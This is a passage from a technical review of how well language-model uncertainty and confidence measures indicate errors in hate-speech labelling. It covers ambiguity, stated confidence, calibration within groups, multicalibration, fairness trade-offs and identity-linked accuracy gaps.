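*L* is the average loss over all texts, and *c* is the share of texts on which the model is confident. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.2 and gives its label a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of tweets. Then at most 5.4% of those confident labels can be wrong (0.2/(4.61 × 0.8)).

This result is the best theoretical reason to use entropy for triage, but it depends on the model being good at the task. If the average loss were 1.0, up to 27% of the confident labels could be wrong. The limit also doesn't restrict which tweets the model gets wrong. If the first model labelled 1,000 tweets, 800 of them confidently, the limit would allow 43 confident errors, and all 43 could be on tweets that condemn sexism.

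### What ambiguity does to the measures

Even this guarantee fails when several answers can be right. Tomov and colleagues proved that, in that case, no calculation on a model's probabilities alone can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model that gives "sexist" and "not sexist" equal probability has an epistemic uncertainty of zero if people are evenly divided and 0.69 if they all agree. Mutual information has a similar weakness. Three models that are each certain of a different label disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly right if people are split equally among the three labels.

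To test this on real questions, the researchers needed to know the true probability of each correct answer. They took 468 questions from a dataset called MAQA and 2,553 from another called AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia supported each correct answer. For example, a model asked for one essential component of the "fire triangle" may answer heat, fuel or oxygen. Wikipedia supported these answers 31, 32 and 25 times, giving true probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For comparison, the researchers used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they treated as having one correct answer each.

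The table shows the fraction of question pairs in which the question with the higher uncertainty score also had the higher epistemic uncertainty. Chance would give 0.5. The ranges cover pretrained and instruction-trained versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers combined the three models to calculate mutual information.

| Measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
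|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Small neural network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Larger models did not solve the problem. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the figure for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. In the versions trained to follow instructions, entropy was close to zero on most questions, even those with several good answers.

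However, the test did not evaluate whether the measures could find wrong answers. A model that always answers "oxygen" when asked to name a part of the fire triangle is always right. Yet if it gives heat and fuel a probability of only 0.01 each, its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.2 nats, because its probabilities are far from the Wikipedia counts. For hate speech, the equivalent finding would be that entropy cannot show how far a model's probabilities are from the spread of people's opinions. Entropy might still help to find labels that are wrong under a platform's written rule.

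*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested the detection of wrong answers more directly, using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer. Another had several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out so much context that the right response was to ask what the user meant. The tests covered 16 uncertainty measures and five models, including GPT-4.1.

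The main score was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well discarding the most uncertain answers removes errors. It is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding them in the best possible order. For semantic entropy, it was 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.43 on questions with several answers, and 0.44 when single-answer and ambiguous questions were mixed. The average score over the five models fell for all 16 uncertainty measures.

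When several answers were acceptable, the models spread their probability over them, so correct answers looked uncertain. For example, a model that knows four equally good answers would give each a probability of 0.25. When a question was ambiguous, however, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, and they almost never asked for clarification. Their uncertainty on ambiguous questions was lower than on questions they got wrong, but this comparison does not show that making a clear question vaguer lowers uncertainty. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only measures that do not need token probabilities, showed the same loss of performance.

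A moderation system could make a similar mistake when it receives a sarcastic reply without the conversation around it. If the model always reads the reply literally, its labels will agree from run to run even if they are wrong.

### Combining uncertainty with a signal for ambiguity

If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores harder to interpret, knowing which questions are ambiguous should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They first trained a small network to use uncertainty measures to predict whether an answer was wrong. Their improved system has two such networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, and weights their predictions by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. In another version, they adjusted the error score directly for ambiguity.

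One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 are acceptable, since the difficulty stops increasing after level 21. A predictor based only on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adjusting for ambiguity reduced this to almost zero.

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B with the two-network system. People labeled which questions were ambiguous in AmbigQA, and a language model did so for TriviaQA. The researchers estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA is ambiguous.

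| Information used to predict errors | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy and predicted ambiguity | 0.513 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy and ambiguity labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| Six uncertainty measures | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| Six measures and predicted ambiguity | 0.571 | 0.795 |
| Six measures and ambiguity labels | 0.575 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity helped a lot when the system otherwise had only semantic entropy, but little when it already had six measures. It often helped more than the labels it was meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity predictor may instead have picked up extra information about errors, since it was only moderately good at recognizing ambiguity (its AUROC was about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on AmbigQA).

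The best result over all the models was an AUROC of 0.904 on TriviaQA. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions they report results on. Still, it shows that uncertainty measures can predict errors well when a system learns how to interpret them. This is compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues, because the proof concerns a model's probabilities alone, whereas the error predictor also learned from answers that had already been marked right or wrong.

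A model's activations may provide another signal of ambiguity. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, then trained a probe on the activations of four open models to distinguish the two. The probe distinguished them much better than existing uncertainty measures did. However, it may have learned the style of the rewritten questions as well as their ambiguity, so it could perform worse on naturally vague questions.

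None of this would catch the misread tweet about slurs. The tweet isn't ambiguous to someone who understands that the writer is condemning the slurs, and the model isn't uncertain about its wrong reading.

### Confidence as a prediction of the model's own labels

If confidence mostly reflects consistency, it should match a model's agreement with itself better than its agreement with people. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this with seven models, among them GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Each model labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each design. The designs combined three choices that a researcher might reasonably make:

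- The prompt asked for both labels together, with offensive language first or hate speech first, or for each label separately.
- It contained one tweet or six. Batches of six cut the cost by about 76%.
- It asked for labels alone or for labels with a confidence from 0 to 100%.

The three runs of each model and design agreed closely, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between designs and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. The models therefore repeated many labels that most annotators rejected.

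The researchers calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence against four standards of agreement.

| Confidence compared with agreement with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model under another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| An individual annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| The majority of annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |

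Users will therefore be misled more if they read 90% confidence as the chance that a person would agree with the label than if they read it as the chance that the model would give the same label again. On offensive language, for example, GPT-5.4's average confidence was 92.5%, but its ECE against an individual annotator was 0.185. If the model was consistently overconfident, the annotator agreed with about 74% of its labels.

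Some disagreement with individual annotators is unavoidable, because annotators also disagree with one another. When measured against the annotators' majority label, the ECE for hate speech was 0.111, only slightly higher than the 0.096 measured against another run of the same model. Part of the error against reruns was probably due to underconfidence. Llama 4 repeated its labels almost perfectly, but its average stated confidence was only 88% for offensive language and 82% for hate speech.

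#### Asking for confidence changed the labels

When the prompt asked for confidence, the share of tweets labelled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the share labelled hate speech fell by 1.0. The fall in hate speech labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose share dropped by 12.3 points, while the other six models together labelled slightly more tweets as hate speech. A researcher who adds a request for confidence to an existing prompt may therefore get different labels as well as confidence scores.

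Stated confidence also depended on how the tweets were presented. When the models received the same tweets in batches of six, their average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points. About 2% of the confidence scores were missing, mostly from batches and from Llama 3.1 8B.

The estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design. The margin of error would be 1.7 percentage points based only on the number of tweets, but including the variation between runs, designs and models raised it to 17.7 points. Human annotators' labels also changed with the instructions, but less. The standard deviation of the share of hate speech was 2.7 points across five versions of the human task, compared with 5.1 points across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence.

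Reiter and colleagues conclude that stated confidence cannot replace a comparison of several designs. That is right for estimating how common hate speech is, because a confidence score does not show how far the total would move. But confidence did help find unstable labels. Its AUROC for identifying tweets whose label changed between designs was between 0.68 and 0.93, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for both categories. Reiter and colleagues do not report how well confidence separated labels that people accepted from labels that people rejected, which a user needs to know for triage.

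### Confident errors that better prompts do not correct

A user who discovers a systematic error will probably try to fix the prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how often this works, using nine models and five collections of toxic or hateful text from social media, gaming, news comments and online forums. The models first labelled each text and stated their confidence, given only the name of the category. The researchers then added definitions, labelled examples or examples chosen by an automatic prompt optimizer.

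These changes corrected 34.8% of the original errors. The rate was highest, at 51.8%, for errors with a stated confidence between 60 and 70%, and fell to 20.8% when stated confidence was above 90%. A sequence of three prompts, which added examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider, corrected only 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones.

With two labels, a model corrects an error by changing the label, so these figures mean that the models seldom abandoned a confident answer. We would expect this if stated confidence reflects how settled the answer is. Keeping a wrong answer is a problem, but some of the "errors" may have been mistakes in the reference labels, which a good model should not copy. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias in the labels, every model again kept more than half of its errors.

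A model that changes its labels easily is not necessarily better. Given a definition of hate speech from a different dataset, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its errors but also changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones.

Some systematic errors may come from the idea of toxicity that a model acquired in training. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. This correlation does not prove that the mismatch in definitions caused the errors, but if it did, that would explain why a new definition in the prompt often failed to remove them.

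The researchers also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. With a broad definition of toxic behaviour in games, average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.4%, but average confidence was almost unchanged, at 88.5% compared with 88.1%. The models adjusted to the definition they received, labelling more texts as toxic under broad definitions and fewer under narrow ones.

Casanova and colleagues interpret confidence as certainty given the instructions. A model can be highly confident that a post meets the definition in the prompt, but it cannot detect that the user supplied the wrong definition. A platform with an outdated hate-speech policy in its prompt should not expect a drop in confidence to reveal the mistake.

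### Does it follow that the measures are unreliable?

The argument that common uncertainty measures do not indicate reliability on contested categories has three premises:

1. Entropy, perplexity and sampling agreement depend on how much a model's outputs vary, not on whether they are correct.
2. A model can make the same error with almost no variation.
3. On contested categories, labels with little variation are not much more likely to be correct than other labels.

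The mathematics establishes what the measures depend on, and the misread tweets and repeated labels show that consistent errors occur. But together these facts prove only that a confident label can be wrong. The weakest premise is that low variation reveals little about accuracy. The two can still be correlated, and a measure that misses some errors is useful if it detects most of them.

The usefulness of an uncertainty measure depends on how many of the model's errors are systematic. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments, gets 200 wrong, and is confident about 720 of the 800 it gets right.

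| Errors made with confidence | Share of confident labels that are wrong | Share of other labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 3% | 69% |
| 100 of 200 | 12% | 56% |
| 180 of 200 | 20% | 20% |

If the model is confident about only 20 of its 200 errors, triage works very well. If it is confident about 100 of them, its confident labels are still clearly more likely to be correct than the rest. If it is confident about 180, confidence is useless, because the model is confident about 90% of its errors and 90% of its correct labels. Real results also vary. GPT-3.5's token probabilities separated errors from correct labels well on the SBIC posts but much less well on Latent Hatred. Neither result supports the claim that low variation is uninformative.

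Chen and colleagues reply that a high AUROC can be misleading because it mostly reflects easy cases, while errors that look certain are the most dangerous. They argue that a system is unsafe if it approves even one high-risk falsehood, and propose measuring how many errors a method catches when it flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. That standard may suit a tool that recommends drug doses, but it is too strict for labelling comments, where people also make mistakes and a platform can check far more than one correct label in a thousand.

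Their point about averages is harder to dismiss. If a model misreads most tweets that condemn sexism and is confident about nearly all of them, its confidence doesn't help find the errors among those tweets. The AUROC for the whole dataset would still barely change if confidence works well on ordinary tweets, because there are many more of them.

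## Calibrated on average and wrong for some groups

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all of a model's labels, so it can be zero even when the model's confidence is misleading for every group in the data. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments about each of two groups of people, A and B, and gives every label a confidence of 0.80.

| Comments about | Labels | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Errors |
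|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 950 | 0.95 | 50 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 0.80 | 650 | 0.65 | 350 |
| Both | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 400 |

The overall ECE is zero, but the model is 15 points underconfident about group A and 15 points overconfident about group B. If a platform accepts every label with confidence of at least 0.80, it lets through 50 errors about group A and 350 about group B.

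Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every group } g.$$

A moderator could group texts by the people they target, by author, by language, or by type, such as sarcasm or counter-speech. Researchers have also compared groups of annotators, which is a different kind of test because annotators supply the reference labels.

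### Grouping loss

Labels with the same confidence can have very different chances of being correct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error the grouping loss and use a breakdown of the Brier score that separates it from miscalibration:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The calibration loss, also called the reliability term, penalizes miscalibration. The grouping loss is the average squared difference between each label's own chance of being correct and the accuracy of all labels with the same confidence. The irreducible loss would remain even if the model knew every label's exact chance of being correct.

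Suppose that in the example every label about group A has a 0.95 chance of being correct and every label about group B has a 0.65 chance. The calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the irreducible loss is 0.1375. They add up to a Brier score of 0.16. A model that gave the two groups confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 would score 0.1375.

In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated test assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

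Nobody knows each label's true chance of being correct, so researchers can only estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. Suppose 70% of the labels with a confidence of 0.70 are correct. If dividing the texts into two halves reveals accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.1², or 0.01. This estimate leaves out any differences within each half, so it may be low only because the researchers divided the texts in the wrong way.

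In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, its confidence was close to its accuracy. But calibration differed by nationality, and was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

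The estimated grouping loss was nevertheless only about 2% of the Brier score, compared with 14% in the example of groups A and B. The grouping loss is itself an average, so severe miscalibration in a small group adds little to it. To find out whether a model is calibrated for a particular group, a researcher has to measure calibration in that group.

### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated for a large group and still be miscalibrated for smaller groups within it. If a model classifies 80% of comments about women correctly, it can assign 0.80 confidence to all of them and be calibrated for that group, even if it misreads most of the comments that defend women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection. The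 groups may overlap, such as comments about women, sarcastic comments, and sarcastic comments about women.

The collection cannot include every possible group, because one of them would be all the comments the model gets wrong, and calibration in every group would then require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that are reasonably large and that a program of limited complexity can identify from the available data. The number of labelled examples needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the groups get smaller.

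The method starts with an existing set of scores and finds a group and a score at which confidence and accuracy differ too much. It shifts those scores by the difference and repeats until no large gap remains. In the example, it would raise the confidence for group A to 0.95 and lower it for group B to 0.65. When groups overlap, correcting the scores for sarcastic comments may disturb the scores for comments about women, so the method may need many rounds. These corrections do not make the scores less accurate overall.

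Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They point out that a model's confidence can be calibrated overall but too low for questions about state capitals and too high for academic citations. Because questions don't come already sorted into groups, the researchers formed some groups by clustering similar prompts and others by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

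Their definition gives small groups less protection because it allows each group an average squared calibration error of *α* divided by the group's share of the data. If *α* is 0.001, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy can be up to 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data, and up to 32 points for one that makes up 1%. A platform could therefore meet the definition and still have very misleading scores for comments about a small minority.

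### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A platform might also want its classifier to miss the same share of hateful posts and flag the same share of harmless ones, whichever group the posts are about. Even perfect calibration within each group does not ensure this. Suppose a classifier gives every post either a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of being hateful, and the platform flags posts above 0.5.

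| | Posts about group C | Posts about group D |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scored 0.9 | 500, of which 450 are hateful | 100, of which 90 are hateful |
| Posts scored 0.1 | 500, of which 50 are hateful | 900, of which 90 are hateful |
| Share of all posts that are hateful | 50% | 18% |
| Hateful posts missed | 10% | 50% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 10% | 1.2% |

The scores mean the same thing for both groups, but the platform misses half of the hateful posts about group D and only a tenth of those about group C.

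Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some conflict of this kind is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions, stated here for hate speech:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Hateful posts have the same average score in each group.
- Harmless posts have the same average score in each group.

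All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of posts about each group is hateful.

A short calculation shows why. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its hateful posts and *y* the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

$$bx + (1-b)y = b, \quad \text{so} \quad (1-b)\,y = b\,(1-x).$$

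If *x* and *y* are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the predictions are perfect. The calculation doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to human reviewers.

The theorem came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, while defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that calibration is difficult to combine even with a much weaker condition, which requires only that a weighted sum of the two error rates be equal across groups.

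Some researchers conclude that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and argues that equal false positive rates have no direct relevance to fairness.

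Calibration within groups is the more useful requirement for triage, because a threshold then means the same thing for every group. But a platform that misses half of the hateful posts about group D still fails the people those posts target. It should also measure the share of hateful posts it misses for each group, even if calibrated scores make some difference in that share unavoidable.

### Withholding uncertain labels can widen the gap

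Triage can also widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that withhold a prediction when their confidence is below a threshold. It used five datasets on which earlier work had found that classifiers relied on misleading cues. In MultiNLI, for example, a classifier decides how two sentences are related and may rely too much on negation words such as "not". The paper grouped examples by their combination of correct label and cue.

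Withholding uncertain predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group improved less or got worse. On MultiNLI, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65 to 75% in the worst group and from 77 to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier withheld more predictions. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

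Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is a prediction's confidence, made positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. If a group has many confident errors, most of the predictions it removes from that group may be correct.

The table illustrates this with three hypothetical groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier withholds predictions with margins between −1 and 1.

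| Average margin | Accuracy on all texts | Accuracy after withholding | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | Down by 73% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | Down by 21% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | Up by 14% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, when a classifier withholds more predictions, its accuracy on the rest steadily rises for a group that starts above 50% and steadily falls for a group that starts below. Withholding predictions therefore makes the remaining labels less accurate for a group the classifier usually gets wrong.

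They also trained classifiers to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy then differed much less between groups, and withholding uncertain predictions helped the worst group about as much as they would expect if the withholding ignored group membership. This training requires knowing each example's group. The classifiers were small networks trained for one task each, so the experiments do not show how often the same thing happens with current language models.

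### Identical sentences about different people

Wang and Song tested whether four current models treat hate speech about different groups alike. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 not. Each template appears seven times, once each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because every group has the same share of hateful sentences, the conflict identified by Kleinberg and colleagues cannot explain any difference in errors.

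For each of seven groups, Wang and Song calculated how much more often a model missed hateful statements about that group than the same statements about the other six. Hy4 Preview missed statements about women more often by 8.3 percentage points, DeepSeek Flash by 4.4 and GLM-5.3-Flash by 1.6. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

One possible reason, suggested by the models' explanations, is that they apply different rules to different groups. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but called the same sentence about women dislike of an individual. Wang and Song compared Hy4's explanations for 30 templates. In 22 of them, Hy4 missed the statement about women and explained that it was a personal matter or didn't attack a group, but mentioned the protected group when explaining its label for another version. These explanations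 may not reveal what caused the labels, but they show that the rule Hy4 stated changed with the target.

HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt only reduced Hy4's excess for women from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. A platform that adds a definition to its prompt may therefore create a new gap without closing the old one.

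Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.8%), compared with about 1.5% of the same statements about the other groups. If it labelled all 96 harmless statements correctly, its "not hateful" labels were right about 75% of the time for women and 95% of the time for the others. The same confidence in "not hateful" would then be much less trustworthy for women. Most posts on a real platform are harmless, so both of these accuracy rates would be higher there.

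The models' stated confidence does not remove this difference. Wang and Song found no systematic difference between groups in average confidence on errors. A threshold that caught half of Hy4's errors in every group would still accept 4.9% of the hateful statements about women as harmless, compared with about 0.8% for the other groups. Confidence was also more useful for some models than others, with an AUROC of 0.925 for GLM but 0.778 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which made 84% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9.

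### A patient's sexual orientation or religion

Mentioning a person's identity can also affect a model's answers to questions on which people agree. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added a sentence about the patient, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual," to 2,364 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Other versions called the patient heterosexual, Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or combined sexual orientation with religion. The added sentence was not supposed to change the correct answer.

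Nine models answered each question ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Testoni and Calixto defined confidence as one minus the ratio of the ten answers' entropy to its maximum. The table shows four of the models. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" | Change in confidence with "homosexual" |
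|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | −2.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | −0.13 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | −5.49 |

The sentence about a heterosexual patient is an important control, because any irrelevant sentence may distract a model. Accuracy fell further with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual" in all four models. The combined effect of two identities could also be hard to predict from their separate effects. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 2.37 points of accuracy for homosexual patients, 1.10 for Catholic patients and 5.58 for patients who were both. OpenBioLLM-70B lost less accuracy when the patient was both homosexual and Catholic than when the patient was described only as homosexual. These results support testing overlapping groups directly instead of adding up the effects of each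 identity.

The evidence that identity damaged calibration is weaker. Testoni and Calixto describe a "calibration crisis" based largely on the Brier score, which rose by 32.0% for OpenBioLLM-70B with "homosexual". The original score was 0.10, so the increase was about 0.03. The uncertainty term of the Brier score, which depends only on accuracy, rose by about the same amount. The model's average confidence and accuracy both fell, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8.

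GPT-4.1-mini is a better example of misleading confidence. Its accuracy fell by about three points while its confidence barely changed, so the gap between them grew from 13 points to 16. The change in the gap is more informative than its size, because the confidence score does not directly estimate the chance of being correct. For example, a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten gets a score of 0.77.

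Some of the errors seem to reflect stereotypes. When GPT-5.1 answered one question without answer options, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney problem to liver disease. After the researchers described the patient as homosexual, it attributed the problem to HIV, which nothing in the case supported. It remained highly confident, so a confidence threshold would not have sent the answer to a doctor for review.

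### Confidence in African languages

A model may also be well calibrated in English but not in other languages. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language tested.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 exam questions that professionals translated into each language. Across seven open models, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English.

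Grimbly calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate rose above its English error rate. The average was 7.6%. It would have been 50.8% if confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, so about half of the shortfall from 100% came from low accuracy and about half from poor ranking.

Calibrating each language separately did not help with this. Adjusting the confidence scores to match accuracy on a sample of checked answers reduced the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the adjustment kept the answers in the same order of confidence, and the share of questions a model could answer stayed at 7.5%.

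It is less clear whether the models were worse at judging their own answers in African languages or found the questions harder. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched African accuracy, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared, because confidence was a poor guide to hard questions in English too. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54 and 91% of the difference remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Neither comparison can separate the two explanations, but speakers of these languages get unreliable confidence scores in either case.

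Larger models did not close the gap. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English improved both accuracy and ranking, but closed only about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty. Hate speech may be even harder than these exam questions, because slurs and coded insults often have no direct translation.

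### Agreement with different groups of annotators

A model may also match some people's judgements better than others'. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested eight classifiers trained on abusive language and three general language models with 7 billion parameters. They used two hate-speech datasets, SBIC and CREHate, that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. They conclude that models are usually least uncertain about texts labelled by men and most uncertain about texts labelled by non-white people.

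Their measure makes this conclusion hard to accept. For each text and annotator, they compared the model's Brier score against the annotator's label with its Brier score against the majority label:

$$\delta = \text{Brier}(\text{annotator's label}) - \text{Brier}(\text{majority label})$$

If the annotator agrees with the majority, *δ* is zero, however uncertain the model is. If the annotator disagrees and the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.9, *δ* is 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.80. The researchers counted how often *δ* was negative, zero or positive for each group of annotators, and measured how far these shares differed from the shares for all annotators. The result depends heavily on how often a group's members disagree with the majority. The model is not given the annotator's identity, so its uncertainty about a text is the same for every annotator.

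The differences were also very small. These are the figures for Mistral-7B, where zero means that a group's shares equal those of all annotators:

| Annotators | SBIC | CREHate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| White women | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Non-white men | 0.0039 | 0.0003 |
| Non-white women | 0.0042 | 0.0015 |

If 7% of a group's labels departed from the majority, compared with 5% of all labels, the group's figure would be about 0.004. Non-white men had one of the highest figures in SBIC and the lowest in CREHate, so the table does not show a consistent disadvantage for non-white annotators. A group that supplied most of the labels would also almost automatically have a figure near zero.

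Urbinati and colleagues place their method within conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees to predictions, but their comparison does not test calibration. They could test it by treating each group's labels in turn as correct and measuring how often the labels the model gave with 80% confidence matched them. Their question is still important because a model calibrated to the judgements of most annotators may be overconfident when judged against the labels of the people a text insults.

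### Calibration to a stereotype

Sabir and colleagues proposed a measure of calibration for gender, which they call Gender-ECE:

$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{female}}\right)$$

Gender-ECE is the average of two expected calibration errors (ECE), one for sentences where the model gives the male pronoun a higher probability and one for sentences where it gives the female pronoun a higher probability. The GenderLex dataset contains sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him", which the researchers also score with "her". Falcon3 had an ECE of 0.081 for male pronouns and 0.217 for female ones, which gives a Gender-ECE of 0.149.

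Gender-ECE averages the ECEs for male and female pronouns, which hides the difference between them, so the separate figures are more useful. A model with an ECE of 0.149 for both pronouns would have the same Gender-ECE as Falcon3. On another dataset, WinoBias, the overall ECE fell from 0.429 for the smaller Gemma-2 model to 0.366 for the larger one. Calibration improved for male pronouns but worsened for female pronouns, where the ECE rose from 0.156 to 0.381.

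Sabir and colleagues also divided the sentences by their human labels, which reversed the result for Falcon3. Its ECE on GenderLex was 0.505 for male labels and 0.363 for female ones. This division cannot show which pronoun is better calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts "he" with a confidence of 0.80 in 100 sentences, and people labelled 80 of them male and 20 female. Its accuracy is 100% on the male sentences and zero on the female ones, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.80. The model looks much worse on the female sentences only because the researcher sorted the sentences by the answer.

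A more serious difficulty is that the test defines correct answers by stereotype. Annotators decided whether each sentence fitted a male or a female stereotype, and the majority's choice became the reference label. The sentence about the lawyer doesn't reveal the lawyer's gender, so a model's answer counts as correct when it prefers the pronoun that people associate with the job. If a well-calibrated model prefers "he" with 80% confidence, its choice matches the stereotype 80% of the time.

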